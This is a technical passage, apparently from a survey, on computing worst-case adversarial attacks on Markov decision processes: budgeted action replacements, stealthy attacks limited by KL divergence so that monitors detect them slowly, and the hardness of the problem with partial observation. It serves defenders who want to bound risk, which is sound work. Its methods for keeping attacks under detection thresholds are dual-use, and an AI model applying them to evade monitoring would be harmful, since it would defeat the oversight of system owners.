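Good approximations are possible in polynomial time, at least for runs of fixed length. McMahan reverses the problem by looking for the policy that uses the least budget to achieve a given value. For an attack, the adversary's state includes the damage it still has to do. At each step, the adversary picks a replacement and assigns a damage target to every possible next state, so that the immediate damage plus the average of these targets is at least its current target. Splitting a target between the next states is again a knapsack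 problem, but the algorithm rounds the targets to keep the number of cases small. The rounding lowers the damage by at most a chosen ε, and the attack never exceeds the budget. The same method works for hard budgets when some replacements use more of the budget than others.

The resulting policies are deterministic but may depend on the past. The additive version has a running time of order H⁷S⁵A·r³/ε³, where H is the number of steps, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and r is the largest reward in a single step. For a 20-day run of the shop with a manager who never randomises, this is about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, even if ε is as large as r. McMahan describes a faster variant, but the result is mainly of theoretical value. It also doesn't cover limits such as "at most two replacements in 95 per cent of runs", for which even approximation is provably hard.

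A tester can often use a simpler method. With one average budget, the linear program's solution randomises at one pair at most. Fixing either of the two choices at that pair gives a deterministic attack, and at least one of these two attacks stays within the budget because their average does. The damage missed by using that attack is at most the difference between the linear program's optimum and the damage the attack does. This difference is small if the choice at the pair matters little. In the chain, all the damage depends on that choice, and the method finds only the attack that does nothing.

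A deterministic adversary can do as much damage as a randomized one if the state contains enough randomness. Suppose the chain's first state includes a continuous temperature reading that has no effect on anything else. The adversary can push twice when the reading is below its median and never otherwise, which does damage of 1/2 without flipping a coin. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (2025) proves a general version of this result for a class of atomless models, in which no single state has positive probability.

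### Early budgeted attacks on trained agents

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) tests budgeted attacks on simulated robots and a lunar lander. The budgets limit the total size of the perturbations instead of their number. The simpler attack, MAS, changes each action by at most b. The other, LAS, can divide a budget B unevenly over a window of H steps.

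LAS simulates the next H steps, uses a gradient to propose a perturbation at each one, and shrinks the proposals until they fit the budget. In one version, it subtracts the same amount from the size of every perturbation and sets negative results to zero. With a budget of 2, for example, proposals of sizes 3, 1 and 0.5 become 2, 0 and 0. The amount subtracted, here 1, is a Lagrange multiplier, and the attack drops every perturbation whose proposed size doesn't exceed it. LAS carries out only the first perturbation, deducts its size from the budget and plans again for the rest of the window. The budget resets when the window ends, so it limits each window rather than the whole run.

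For a fair comparison, Lee and colleagues set b = B/H. On the lunar lander, with a window of 5 steps and a budget of 3, only LAS noticeably reduced the agent's reward. With a budget of 5, MAS also had a visible effect, but LAS did much more damage. The advantage of LAS shrank at higher budgets, where both attacks did close to the most damage they could. In one run, LAS made the lander take off again and hover after landing, which wasted fuel. Each result for the lander comes from only ten runs.

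LAS is still far from an optimal attack. As printed, the algorithm advances its simulation with the victim's unperturbed actions, so it doesn't simulate the states that its own interference would lead to. In a version of the two-step chain with continuous actions, the simulated run would end after the first hold, without reaching the second state. The convergence theorem that Lee and colleagues cite guarantees only a point close to a local minimum of the victim's reward, and they say its assumptions about noise are hard to verify.

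Fatkhullin, He and colleagues later developed gradient-based methods for problems where one change of variables makes both the objective and the constraints convex (*Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity*, 2025). These methods provably come close to a global optimum. Occupancy measures provide such a change of variables for the damage and the average budget in a finite attack problem, but Lee and colleagues give none for perturbations that pass through a simulator and a neural network. Fatkhullin and colleagues tested their methods on least-squares and geometric-programming problems, not on attacks.

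## Limits on how far behaviour may depart from normal

A budget on replacements limits what the adversary does, but an owner who monitors the system usually sees only the results. Limiting the size of each change has a similar weakness. *Analysis of Attacks on Controlled Stochastic Systems*, Russo's 2022 licentiate thesis, argues that such a limit guarantees nothing about how visible an attack is. If demand in the shop were exactly 6 every day, for example, the next day's stock would reveal a one-item change to any order. When demand is random, the same change is much harder to detect.

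A defender may therefore want to know how much damage an attack could do while the system's behaviour stays statistically close to normal. Russo and Proutiere formulate this as an optimisation problem and solve an approximate version by linear programming. The exact problem is also a convex program, although their preprint describes it as hard. The approximation can understate the worst damage considerably.

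### Relative entropy and average divergence

Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a probability distribution p departs from a reference distribution q:

KL(p, q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution under attack, p, from the normal distribution, q, is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose a bad outcome normally has probability 0.1 and an attack raises it to 0.3. The divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.154. Swapping the two probabilities changes it to about 0.116. If p gives a positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under q, the divergence is infinite.

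In the attack problem, q is the normal next-state distribution P(·|s,a) after the victim intends a in s, and p is the distribution under attack, P_φ(·|s,a) = Σ_ā φ(ā|s,a)P(·|s,ā). The average divergence weights each pair (s,a) by how often it occurs under the attack:

I(φ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) KL(P_φ(·|s,a), P(·|s,a))

I is the average amount of statistical evidence each step gives a defender. When the permitted false-alarm rate δ is small, even the best test needs about ln(1/δ)/I steps on average to detect the change. With δ = 0.001 and I = 0.154, that is about 45 steps. Because this limit applies to every test, a defender can study the worst case without first choosing a monitor. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies* (2018) used relative entropy for this reason when it compared the impact of several kinds of attack on control systems with random noise.

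Any finite limit on I completely rules out a change with infinite divergence, even if the divergence is infinite only because of a rare outcome. In Russo and Proutiere's shop, demand follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6. If the shop rarely sells out, cutting an order by one item has a divergence of about 0.09. Adding one item has an infinite divergence, because on a day without demand the shop would end up with more stock than the original order could have left. Only about one day in 400 has no demand, but the limit still excludes the extra item, so the calculation ignores any damage it could do. A defender can avoid this by giving very rare outcomes a small positive probability in the model instead of zero.

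### A linear upper bound

The average divergence is awkward to optimise directly because the attack's probabilities appear inside a logarithm. Russo and Proutiere remove them with the log-sum inequality. For non-negative numbers u_i and positive numbers v_i,

(Σ u_i) ln(Σ u_i / Σ v_i) ≤ Σ u_i ln(u_i / v_i).

They apply it to each next state s′, with one term for each replacement the attack uses. The term for ā has u = φ(ā|s,a)P(s′|s,ā) and v = φ(ā|s,a)P(s′|s,a). On the right-hand side, φ cancels inside the logarithm. Adding up over all next states gives

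KL(P_φ(·|s,a), P(·|s,a)) ≤ Σ_ā φ(ā|s,a) k(s,a,ā),

where k(s,a,ā) = KL(P(·|s,ā), P(·|s,a)) is the divergence of always executing ā. A tester can compute every k before looking for an attack.

In terms of the occupancy measure, a limit of ε on this upper bound is

Σ_{s,a,ā} ξ(s,a,ā) k(s,a,ā) ≤ ε.

This is another average budget, except that a replacement uses k units instead of 1. Leaving the action alone uses none. The problem is therefore a linear program with one extra constraint, and some optimal attack randomises at no more than one pair (s,a).

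The gap between the two sides of the inequality at a pair is

Σ_ā φ(ā|s,a) KL(P(·|s,ā), P_φ(·|s,a)),

which measures how much the next state reveals about which replacement the adversary executed. If the attack always executes the same action at that pair, there is nothing to reveal and the bound is exact. If the attack mixes replacements with different effects, the bound is too high.

### Why the exact problem is convex

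According to the preprint, the exact problem is hard to solve even when both the damage and the divergence are long-run averages, because the divergence makes the maximisation problem convex in the occupancy measure, so solutions lie on the boundary of the feasible set. Convexity would be an obstacle if the adversary were maximising the divergence. But the divergence is only subject to an upper limit, I ≤ ε, and the points where a convex function is at or below a limit form a convex set.

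It remains to check that I really is convex in ξ. The preprint does not contain the following derivation. Write ξ(s,a) for Σ_ā ξ(s,a,ā), the share of time in which the state is s and the victim intends a, and define

y(s,a,s′) = Σ_ā ξ(s,a,ā) P(s′|s,ā).

This is the share of steps that go from s to s′ after the victim intends a. The attacked transition probability P_φ(s′|s,a) is y(s,a,s′)/ξ(s,a). Substituting it into the average divergence gives

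I = Σ_{s,a,s′} y(s,a,s′) ln [ y(s,a,s′) / (ξ(s,a)P(s′|s,a)) ].

Each term has the form y ln(y/m), where m = ξ(s,a)P(s′|s,a). Both y and m are linear in ξ, because P is known. The function y ln(y/m) is jointly convex, meaning that it is convex when y and m vary together. For any two points (y₁, m₁) and (y₂, m₂) and a weight λ between 0 and 1, the log-sum inequality, with u-values λy₁ and (1 − λ)y₂ and v-values λm₁ and (1 − λ)m₂, shows that the function at the weighted average of the points is at most the weighted average of its two values. A jointly convex function of linear expressions is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex, so I is convex in ξ.

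The flow constraints and the damage are linear in ξ, so the adversary maximises a linear function over a convex set. This holds for both discounted and long-run averages, provided that damage and divergence use the same kind of average. Mixing a discounted return with a long-run divergence reintroduces products of unknowns. Russo and Proutiere therefore did not need to replace the exact divergence, and the inequality they use to replace it is enough to prove this. The claim at issue is in their 2021 preprint; the paper later appeared at the 2022 American Control Conference, and Russo's thesis covers the same attack.

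A close precedent from control research is *Ordinary Differential Equation Methods For Markov Decision Processes* (Bušić and Meyn, 2016), in which a controller chooses transition probabilities and is penalised by their average relative entropy from the normal ones. The controller cannot influence part of the next state, such as the weather. Bušić and Meyn prove that the average reward minus the penalty is concave in the joint distribution of the current state and the controllable part of the next state. Their proof also uses the joint convexity of relative entropy and the fact that the normal reference is linear in that joint distribution. An attacker, unlike their controller, can only mix the rows P(·|s,ā) of the available replacements, but the argument still works because y is linear in ξ. *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback-Leibler Cost* (2018) also casts the average-reward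 problem as a convex program.

Joint convexity is needed because the reference, ξ(s,a)P(s′|s,a), changes with the attack: interference also affects how often each pair (s,a) occurs. When an agent imitates an expert, as in an example from *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024), the reference stays fixed, so convexity in the agent's own occupancy measure is enough.

*Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) describes behaviour with a counterpart to the table y that lists the probability of each combination of state, action and next state. "Adversarial" here means that the losses change arbitrarily from one run to the next, but nobody tampers with the learner's actions. After each run, the algorithm computes a new table that reduces the loss without moving too far from the previous table in relative entropy. This step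 reduces to a convex problem whose only constraints are that the variables be non-negative.

The exact program has the same unknowns and flow constraints as the linear program. For the shop, its divergence limit is a sum of 46,656 logarithmic terms, one for each pair and next stock level, or only 1,296 if the manager never randomises. Interior-point methods can solve such programs to any chosen accuracy, though the logarithms usually prevent an exact rational answer. Russo and Proutiere's code uses CVXPY, a general package for convex optimisation that accepts relative-entropy terms.

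### How much the linear program understates the damage

Suppose the victim makes the same decision at every step. Its normal action leads to a bad outcome, which does damage of 1, with probability 0.1. The only replacement action leads to the bad outcome with probability 0.5. If the adversary replaces the action with probability p, the bad outcome has probability 0.1 + 0.4p.

Always replacing the action gives a divergence of 0.511. Replacing it half the time gives the bad outcome a probability of 0.3, so the exact divergence is 0.154. The linear bound follows the chord between "never replace" and "always replace", so it is half of 0.511, or 0.255. The exact divergence is a convex curve below that chord.

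With a limit of 0.154, the exact program therefore allows p = 0.5, but the linear program allows only p = 0.30. The highest probability of the bad outcome is 0.30 under the exact program and 0.22 under the linear one. Other limits give the following results.

| Limit on average divergence | Worst probability, exact program | Worst probability, linear program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.145 | 0.108 |
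| 0.05 | 0.207 | 0.139 |
| 0.154 | 0.300 | 0.220 |
| 0.511 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The linear program's relative error is greatest when the limit is strict. At a limit of 0.01, the attack raises the probability of the bad outcome by 0.045 according to the exact program and by only 0.008 according to the linear one. For small departures, the exact divergence is much smaller than the linear bound because it grows with the square of p, whereas the bound grows in proportion to p.

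Every attack that the linear program allows also satisfies the exact limit, so the damage it computes is achievable, but a worse attack may exist. An owner who treats 0.22 as the maximum could underestimate the risk. The two programs give the same result if the exact optimum uses a single executed action at every pair it reaches. Otherwise, the exact optimum may randomise at many pairs, because the exact problem's feasible set has a curved boundary and the corner argument that limited randomisation to one pair does not apply.

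As with a budget on replacements, a defender can get an upper bound by replacing the limit with a penalty of β per unit of divergence. In the example, the best penalised damage per step at a penalty of 1 is 0.159, so the bound is 0.159 + 0.154, or about 0.312. A penalty of 0.741 gives the lowest bound, 0.300. For any positive limit, the lowest bound always equals the optimum of the exact program, because doing nothing has zero divergence and so lies strictly inside the limit.

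With the price fixed, the adversary again has a Bellman equation, but it now chooses a whole distribution φ(·|s,a) at each pair:

D_β(s,a) = max_φ [ Σ_ā φ(ā|s,a)c(s,a,ā) − β KL(P_φ(·|s,a), P(·|s,a)) + γ Σ_{s′} P_φ(s′|s,a) Σ_{a′} π(a′|s′)D_β(s′,a′) ]

The expression in brackets is concave in φ(·|s,a), so each update requires solving a small convex program at every state-action pair. For discounted totals, the amount to add back is βε/(1 − γ). In the example, a penalty weight of 0.741 makes p = 0.5 the only optimal choice. A penalty on the linear bound, like a penalty on replacements, could at best make p = 0.5 tie with always replacing the action and never replacing it.

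### Limits at each state and monitors that also see rewards

An average limit allows a large departure at one pair if the attack does not change behaviour at others. Suppose the decision in the example arises only on every second step, and the adversary can do nothing on the steps in between. An average limit of 0.077 then permits a divergence of 0.154 on each step where the decision arises, and the bad outcome there has probability 0.30. If the limit of 0.077 applied to each step separately, the probability would be at most 0.235.

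Separate limits are rectangular. *Robust Phi-Divergence MDPs* (2022) studies robust Markov decision processes with such limits, including limits on relative entropy, and uses duality to turn the subproblems into convex problems with two variables. For an attack, this model is a relaxation, because it allows every distribution close enough to normal, including those that no replacement could produce. In the example, it would allow probabilities above 0.5 once the limit exceeds 0.511.

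If the owner also sees the rewards, and these depend on the executed action, they provide further evidence of an attack. Russo and Proutiere add the relative entropy of the reward to that of the next state. This sum can understate the evidence, because the same replacement affects both signals and makes them correlated. Suppose the example also has a reward signal that is low with probability 0.1 normally and 0.5 under the replacement, independently of the outcome once the executed action is fixed. With p = 0.5, the separate divergences add up to 0.307, but the joint divergence is 0.325. A monitor should therefore examine the two signals jointly. The exact problem stays convex if y records each combination of next state and reward, because the entries of y are still linear in ξ.

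### Comparing victim policies

An owner can also fix a level of damage and look for the smallest divergence that any attack needs to cause it, rather than fix the divergence and maximise the damage. Russo and Proutiere propose this minimum as a measure of how hard attacks are to detect under different victim policies. If an attacker must depart further from normal under one policy to cause the same damage, the owner gets more evidence from each step.

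Minimising the linear bound subject to a limit on the victim's average reward is again a linear program. But the minimum of an upper bound can be higher than the true minimum. In the example, the bound gives a divergence of 0.255 for raising the probability of the bad outcome to 0.3, when 0.154 is enough. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001, an owner relying on the bound would expect the best test to detect the attack after about 27 steps, when it would actually take about 45.

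The error can also reverse a comparison between the policy in the example, A, and another policy, B. Suppose that under B the bad outcome normally has probability 0.08 and the only replacement action raises it to exactly 0.3. An attack must then replace the action every time to reach 0.3, so the linear bound is exact and equals 0.205.

| | Least divergence, linear program | Least divergence, exact program |
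|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.255 | 0.154 |
| Policy B | 0.205 | 0.205 |

An owner who relied on the linear program would conclude that attacks are easier to detect under A, when they are actually easier under B. The exact version avoids this mistake and is also a convex program, because it minimises a convex function over a polytope.

### The stock-control simulation

Russo and Proutiere tested the linear program on the shop, with a manager who follows the optimal ordering policy. They compared its attack with a size-limited attack and a deterministic attack penalised for divergence. Each attack began after the stock had settled into its usual pattern, and the results are averages over 100 simulated runs. They chose settings that reduced the manager's performance by similar amounts, then used two standard statistical tests to compare how quickly an owner could notice each attack. One test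 is given the attack's effect on the transitions, and the other estimates it from data.

The attack from the linear program took roughly three times as long to detect as the size-limited one. An owner who tests a monitor only against size-limited attacks may therefore expect it to react much faster than it would in the worst case. In the penalised problem, the penalty is on average the linear bound, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with a deterministic optimum. The penalised deterministic attack had an average divergence of either about 0.56 or zero, depending on the size of the penalty.

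The simulation used discounted divergence as a substitute for the long-run average. In the reported results, the discounted figure never exceeded the long-run one, so an attack that met the discounted limit could still break a long-run limit of the same size. The two figures coincided for large discount factors, consistent with a theorem in the paper. For example, if a process halves its distance from its long-run behaviour at every step, the theorem bounds the error from this substitution by about 12 per cent of the largest divergence at γ = 0.95 and 2 per cent at γ = 0.99.

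The study covers one shop and one ordering policy, and its adversary knows the demand distribution exactly. A second example, a linear system with continuous actions, needs different methods. Russo and Proutiere did not solve the exact program for the shop, so we do not know how much their linear program understates the worst damage to it.

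## Constraints that tie choices together, and their convex relaxations

The average budget and the divergence limit constrain the attack as a whole, but within those limits the adversary can still choose its replacements separately at every pair (s,a). An adversary that cannot tell two states apart must use the same replacement probabilities in both, which generally makes its problem non-convex even in the occupancy measure.

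Consider a variant of the two-step chain in which the adversary must hold first and push second. A hold in the first state now leads to the second state, and a push there ends the run without damage. In the second state, a push causes a failure, as before. An adversary that sees the state does damage of 1. If both states look the same to it, it pushes with the same probability x in both, and the expected damage is

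x(1 − x).

This is at most 1/4, at x = 1/2. Always pushing and never pushing both do no damage, so this adversary has to randomise.

Let u and z again be the probabilities that a run includes a push in the first and in the second state. A run reaches the second state with probability 1 − u, so the flow constraints require only 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 − u. The push probability is u in the first state and z/(1 − u) in the second. If these must be equal, then z = u(1 − u), so the possible pairs (u, z) form an arc instead of a triangle. The arc is not convex, because it contains (0, 0) and (1, 0) but not their midpoint (1/2, 0).

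In general, if the adversary must use the same replacement probabilities at two pairs i and j, then for every replacement ā

ξ(i,ā) Σ_b ξ(j,b) = ξ(j,ā) Σ_b ξ(i,b).

This equal-ratio constraint is bilinear because each side is a product of unknown flows. Such constraints arise whenever the same attack probabilities must apply across multiple settings, such as several states, time weightings or possible environments.

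A tie doesn't hinder the adversary if it wants the same action everywhere. In the original chain, a tied adversary does damage of x², so it sets x = 1. If there is only one unknown probability, as in the variant, the adversary can plot the damage and read off the maximum, but the problem becomes hard when there are many unknowns.

### An adversary that cannot tell states apart

Suppose the adversary sees only a state's colour, which is red, green or blue. Each run picks two different colours at random and passes through one state of each. The run fails if the adversary pushes in exactly one of the two states. An adversary without memory has to assign one action to each colour, either push or don't push, so at least two colours get the same action. At most two of the three pairs then lead to failure, so the highest failure probability it can cause is 2/3. Randomising does not help, because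 the failure probability is linear in each colour's push probability when the other two are fixed.

With many colours and an arbitrary list of possible pairs, finding the best assignment is the maximum-cut problem. The attack problem is therefore NP-hard when the adversary cannot tell some states apart, even if every run has only two steps.

The problem is also hard for an adversary that observes nothing. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (partially observable Markov decision processes), Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) study a "blind" controller, which draws its action from the same distribution at every step. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a controller can keep its expected discounted cost below a given target. An adversary faces the same problem if it cannot see the state and the victim always intends the same action.

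The proof starts from the independent-set problem, which is to find the largest set of nodes in a graph with no link between any two of them. Each node becomes a state, and action a moves the run from any node to node a. A move incurs a cost if it stays at the same node or goes to a linked one. The controller always draws its action from the same distribution, so the nodes it visits are independent draws.

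If the policy draws its next node evenly from an independent set of size k, it never moves to a linked node and repeats a node with probability 1/k. Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that no distribution does better than 1/k when k is the size of the largest independent set. The lowest cost, minus a known constant for the random starting node, therefore determines that size. In an attack version, every move that isn't costly does damage of 1.

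The best attack may also have irrational probabilities. For example, suppose a victim starts in one of two modes with equal probability and earns 1 per step in the first and 2 per step in the second. One replacement action shuts the victim down only in the first mode, and another only in the second. The adversary cannot see the mode. With γ = 0.9, it does best by using the first replacement with probability (11√2 − 12)/9, or about 0.395, and the second otherwise. This reduces the victim's return from 15 to about 2.65, whereas using only the second replacement reduces it to 6.

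This example follows a construction that Vlassis and colleagues use to show that the blind-controller problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given integer. Nobody knows whether the square-root problem is in NP. The difficulty concerns only exact answers, since the example is a convex problem and software can quickly compute the probabilities to many digits. The independent-set result is the more serious obstacle in practice.

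A blind adversary can find its best deterministic attack by trying each action in turn, but optimising a randomised attack is NP-hard. Under an average budget, by contrast, randomised attacks are easy to optimise and deterministic ones are hard. Vlassis and colleagues also show that the blind adversary's randomised problem is easy when every action's transition matrix is symmetric and the damage in each state is proportional to that state's starting probability, because some deterministic choice is then optimal.

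When more states look alike to the adversary, the damage can be a more complicated function of the attack. Müller and Montúfar prove that if only the action probabilities at one observation vary, the return is a ratio of polynomials whose degree is at most the number of states that can produce that observation. In the chain variant, two states look alike and the damage has degree 2. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that some optimal memoryless policy has limited randomness. According to Müller and Montúfar, this policy has to mix, in the worst case, as many actions at an observation as there are states that can produce it. If the adversary can identify every state, that number is 1, so a deterministic attack is enough, as in the basic problem.

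### What a clock or a memory changes

In the chain variant, an adversary that knows the time step can hold at the first step and push at the second, which raises the damage from 1/4 to 1. One bit of memory that records whether it has already acted has the same effect. In the colour example, an adversary that remembers its first action can take the opposite action in the second state and cause a failure every time.

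A tester who considers only memoryless attacks may therefore seriously underestimate the risk. Tying the attacker's choices together makes sense only if the real adversary is bound by the same constraint, for example because its interference comes from a fixed circuit with no internal state.

Memory does not remove every constraint that ties an adversary's choices together. Suppose a run starts in one of two equally likely states and ends after one step. If a push causes a failure in one state and a hold causes a failure in the other, an adversary that cannot tell the states apart does damage of 1/2. Memory does not help because there are no earlier steps to remember.

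The problem also remains computationally hard with limited memory. *My Brain is Full* (2013) points out that a controller with k memory states is equivalent to a memoryless controller in a larger process, whose states combine the original state with the contents of the memory. The hardness results for memoryless controllers therefore also apply to controllers with limited memory. Unlimited memory makes the problem harder still, as shown by results for ordinary controllers that do not see the state, which Vlassis and colleagues and Müller and Montúfar collect.

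| What the controller can use | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Current observation | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Whole history, runs of fixed length | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Whole history, endless runs | undecidable | undecidable |
| True state | polynomial time | polynomial time |

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe it is larger than NP. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether some controller reaches a given target. The two columns agree in the history rows because randomising does not improve the optimal value when the controller can use everything it has seen.

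The last row is still useful to testers. An adversary that sees the true state can do at least as much damage as any other, whatever the other observes or remembers, so the ordinary linear program gives an upper bound on the damage all the others can do.

### One attack under two time weightings

The condition that Russo and Proutiere met when they combined a discounted return with a long-run average is also an equal-ratio constraint.

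Suppose a machine runs until the adversary pushes it, and each push stops it for one step. If the adversary never pushes, the machine runs all the time under either weighting. If the adversary always pushes, the machine runs every second step, so its long-run share of running time is 1/2. Its discounted share with γ = 0.5 is 2/3, because the machine starts out running and earlier steps count for more.

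Now take the average of the two attacks under each weighting.

| | Share of time running | Share of time with a push | Implied push probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 2/5 |

Each row on its own is the occupancy measure of some attack, but no single push probability produces both rows, so the set of possible pairs of measures is non-convex. An adversary that tosses a coin before the run and remembers the result can produce both averages, so the non-convexity comes from requiring a stationary attack.

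The constraint does not make the problem non-convex if each state can occur at only one time. Two discounted measures then differ at each state by a known factor, so the adversary needs only one of them. In the original chain, for example, the second state can occur only at the second step. An adversary that discounts damage at 0.95 and pushes at 0.99 then solves a linear program, maximising 0.95z subject to a limit on u + 0.99z.

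### One attack for several possible environments

A tester who doesn't know exactly how the environment behaves may want a single attack that does well on average over several possible environments. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, study the corresponding problem for an ordinary agent that has estimated its environment from limited data. They point out that the policy has a separate occupancy measure in each possible environment and that these measures must all give the same action probabilities, which makes the set of feasible measures non-convex.

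For example, suppose that in environment A a failure requires two pushes, and in environment B it requires two holds. In both, the wrong first action ends the run. A has probability 0.6 and B has probability 0.4. If the adversary pushes with probability x in the first state and y in the second, the expected damage is

0.6xy + 0.4(1 − x)(1 − y).

Always pushing does damage of 0.6, and never pushing does 0.4. Under the average of these two attacks' occupancy measures, the adversary in A pushes in the first state half the time and always pushes in the second state when the run reaches it. In B, it holds in the first state half the time and always holds in the second state when the run reaches it. The adversary would therefore have to set y = 1 in A and y = 0 in B, which is impossible if it does not know which environment it is in.

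Never pushing is also a local optimum, because a small increase in x or y lowers the damage. An adversary that improves its attack only in small steps can end up there, even though always pushing does 50 per cent more damage. Memory does not help in this example, because the first action already determines which environment the attack can succeed in.

Wang and colleagues guarantee only a stationary point for a fixed set of data. As data accumulate, their estimate concentrates on the true environment, so the tie between environments matters less, and under further assumptions the method approaches a global optimum.

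On Frozen Lake, a small grid benchmark, the most cautious version of the method had an average loss of 32.85 with only five data points. A method that treated its estimated environment as exact had a loss of 37.06, and the best policy for the true environment had 32.50. This suggests that the local method can work well on a small problem. But the losses were measured in the true environment, so they don't show how close the method came to the global optimum of its own objective.

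### Mixing attacks from a library

An adversary might look for the best way to combine a few ready-made attack policies. The difficulty depends on when it chooses between them. If it picks one at random at the start of each run, the expected damage is the weighted average of the policies' damages, so it should always pick the most damaging one. If it draws a policy at every step, using the same weights in every state, its choices in different states are tied together.

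In the chain variant, suppose the library consists of "always push" and "always hold". Neither policy does any damage on its own, nor does choosing between them at the start of the run. Choosing between them with equal probability at every step does damage of 1/4.

Finding the best weights is NP-hard in general because the blind-controller problem is a special case. If the library contains, for each action, a policy that always takes that action, then drawing a policy from it at every step is the same as running a blind controller.

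### Linked uncertainty about transitions and rewards

The same difficulty arises in robust Markov decision processes when one unknown quantity affects the transitions in several states. In the shop, for example, an unknown demand rate affects the next day's stock at every stock level. The uncertainty set is then not rectangular, because the worst transition at one level may require a different demand rate from the worst transition at another.

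Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), whom Li and colleagues cite, proved that evaluating a fixed policy over such sets is strongly NP-hard, even if linear inequalities describe the set. "Strongly" means that the problem remains hard even if all the numbers in it are small. If the set is instead a product over states, described by linear and convex quadratic constraints, then even finding the best policy to accuracy ε takes time polynomial in the problem's size and in log(1/ε).

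For non-rectangular sets, the independent-set construction rules out a running time polynomial in 1/ε in general, unless NP-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms. Li and colleagues say such a running time is the best one can realistically hope for. In a graph with n nodes, different sizes of the largest independent set give costs that differ by at least 1/n², so an accuracy somewhat finer than that distinguishes them. An algorithm polynomial in n and 1/ε would therefore find the size in polynomial time. Once the state records the last move, costs depend only on the state, and a blind controller's options form a non-rectangular uncertainty set of the required kind.

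Ordinary value iteration treats each state separately, so on such problems it finds the worst case over the rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains the true set, instead of over the true set itself. If the original chain has the constraint x + y ≤ 1, the worst damage is 1/4, at x = y = 1/2. The rectangular hull is the whole square of pairs (x, y), so value iteration gives a bound of 1.

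Linked uncertainty is much easier to handle when it affects only rewards. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, assume that the transitions are known and that the whole table of rewards lies within a distance α of a nominal table. For a fixed policy, the worst return is

nominal return − α‖d‖_q,

where d lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. If the distance between reward tables is the p-norm, q is the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the ordinary Euclidean distance, both are 2.

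Suppose a victim makes 3 expected discounted visits to one pair and 4 to another, and α = 1. The worst loss is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which the adversary causes by lowering the two rewards by 0.6 and 0.8. Under a rectangular model, the adversary could lower both rewards by 1, for a loss of 7.

The problem is easy because changing the rewards doesn't change how often the victim visits each state-action pair. The unknown rewards are multiplied only by known visit frequencies, so there are no products of unknowns. Gadot and colleagues also prove that a stationary policy is enough for a defender who chooses the policy. The defender's problem is a convex program in the occupancy measure because the defender maximizes a linear return minus a norm, and norms are convex.

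An adversary that can change both actions and rewards also controls the occupancy measure, so it maximises a linear function plus a norm. This objective is convex, so maximising it is generally a non-convex problem. The problem remains easy if the limit applies to the sum of all reward changes (p = 1). The adversary then puts the entire allowed reward change on the most visited state-action pair, so a tester can solve one linear program for each pair and take the largest result.

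### Linear bounds on a product

When a tied problem is too hard to solve exactly, a tester can still compute an upper bound on the damage. The simplest relaxation drops the tie, which is equivalent to assuming that the adversary sees everything. In the chain variant, this bound is 1, while the true value is 1/4.

McCormick envelopes, which Garth McCormick introduced in 1976, give a tighter bound by replacing each product with linear inequalities. Let v = 1 − x be the probability of a hold and let w stand for the product xv. If x lies between x_L and x_U, and v lies between v_L and v_U, then

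(x_U − x)(v − v_L) ≥ 0 and (x − x_L)(v_U − v) ≥ 0,

because no factor is negative. Multiplying out and writing w for xv gives two upper bounds:

w ≤ x_U v + v_L x − x_U v_L

w ≤ v_U x + x_L v − x_L v_U

The other two combinations of factors give lower bounds in the same way:

w ≥ x_L v + v_L x − x_L v_L

w ≥ x_U v + v_U x − x_U v_U

Together these are the tightest bounds on the product that a convex relaxation can give when all it knows is the two ranges.

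In the chain variant, x and v both range from 0 to 1, so the upper bounds are w ≤ v and w ≤ x. Since v = 1 − x, the largest possible w is 1/2, at x = 1/2. This lowers the bound from 1 to 1/2, which is still twice the true value.

Narrower ranges give tighter bounds. If x lies between 0 and 1/2, then v lies between 1/2 and 1, and the first upper bound becomes

w ≤ v/2 + x/2 − 1/4 = 1/4,

because x + v = 1. If x lies between 1/2 and 1, the second upper bound also gives 1/4. Splitting the range of x at 1/2 therefore gives exactly the true worst damage.

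For a larger attack problem, let θ(ā) be the probability of replacement ā shared by the tied pairs, and let D(i) = Σ_b ξ(i,b) be the total flow at pair i. Then ξ(i,ā) = θ(ā)D(i) must hold at every tied pair. Replacing each equation with the four McCormick inequalities relaxes the problem to a linear program.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats the splitting. It keeps the most damaging attack found so far, which gives a lower bound on the worst damage. For each range of the unknowns, it solves a relaxation, which gives an upper bound on the damage in that range. It discards any range whose upper bound is no higher than the damage already found and splits the others, stopping when the gap between the highest remaining upper bound and the lower bound is small enough.

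In the chain variant, the first relaxation gives an upper bound of 1/2, attained at x = 1/2. The actual attack at this x does damage of 1/4, so the worst damage lies between 1/4 and 1/2. After the algorithm splits the range at 1/2, both halves have an upper bound of 1/4. Neither can contain a better attack, so the algorithm stops, having proved that 1/4 is optimal.

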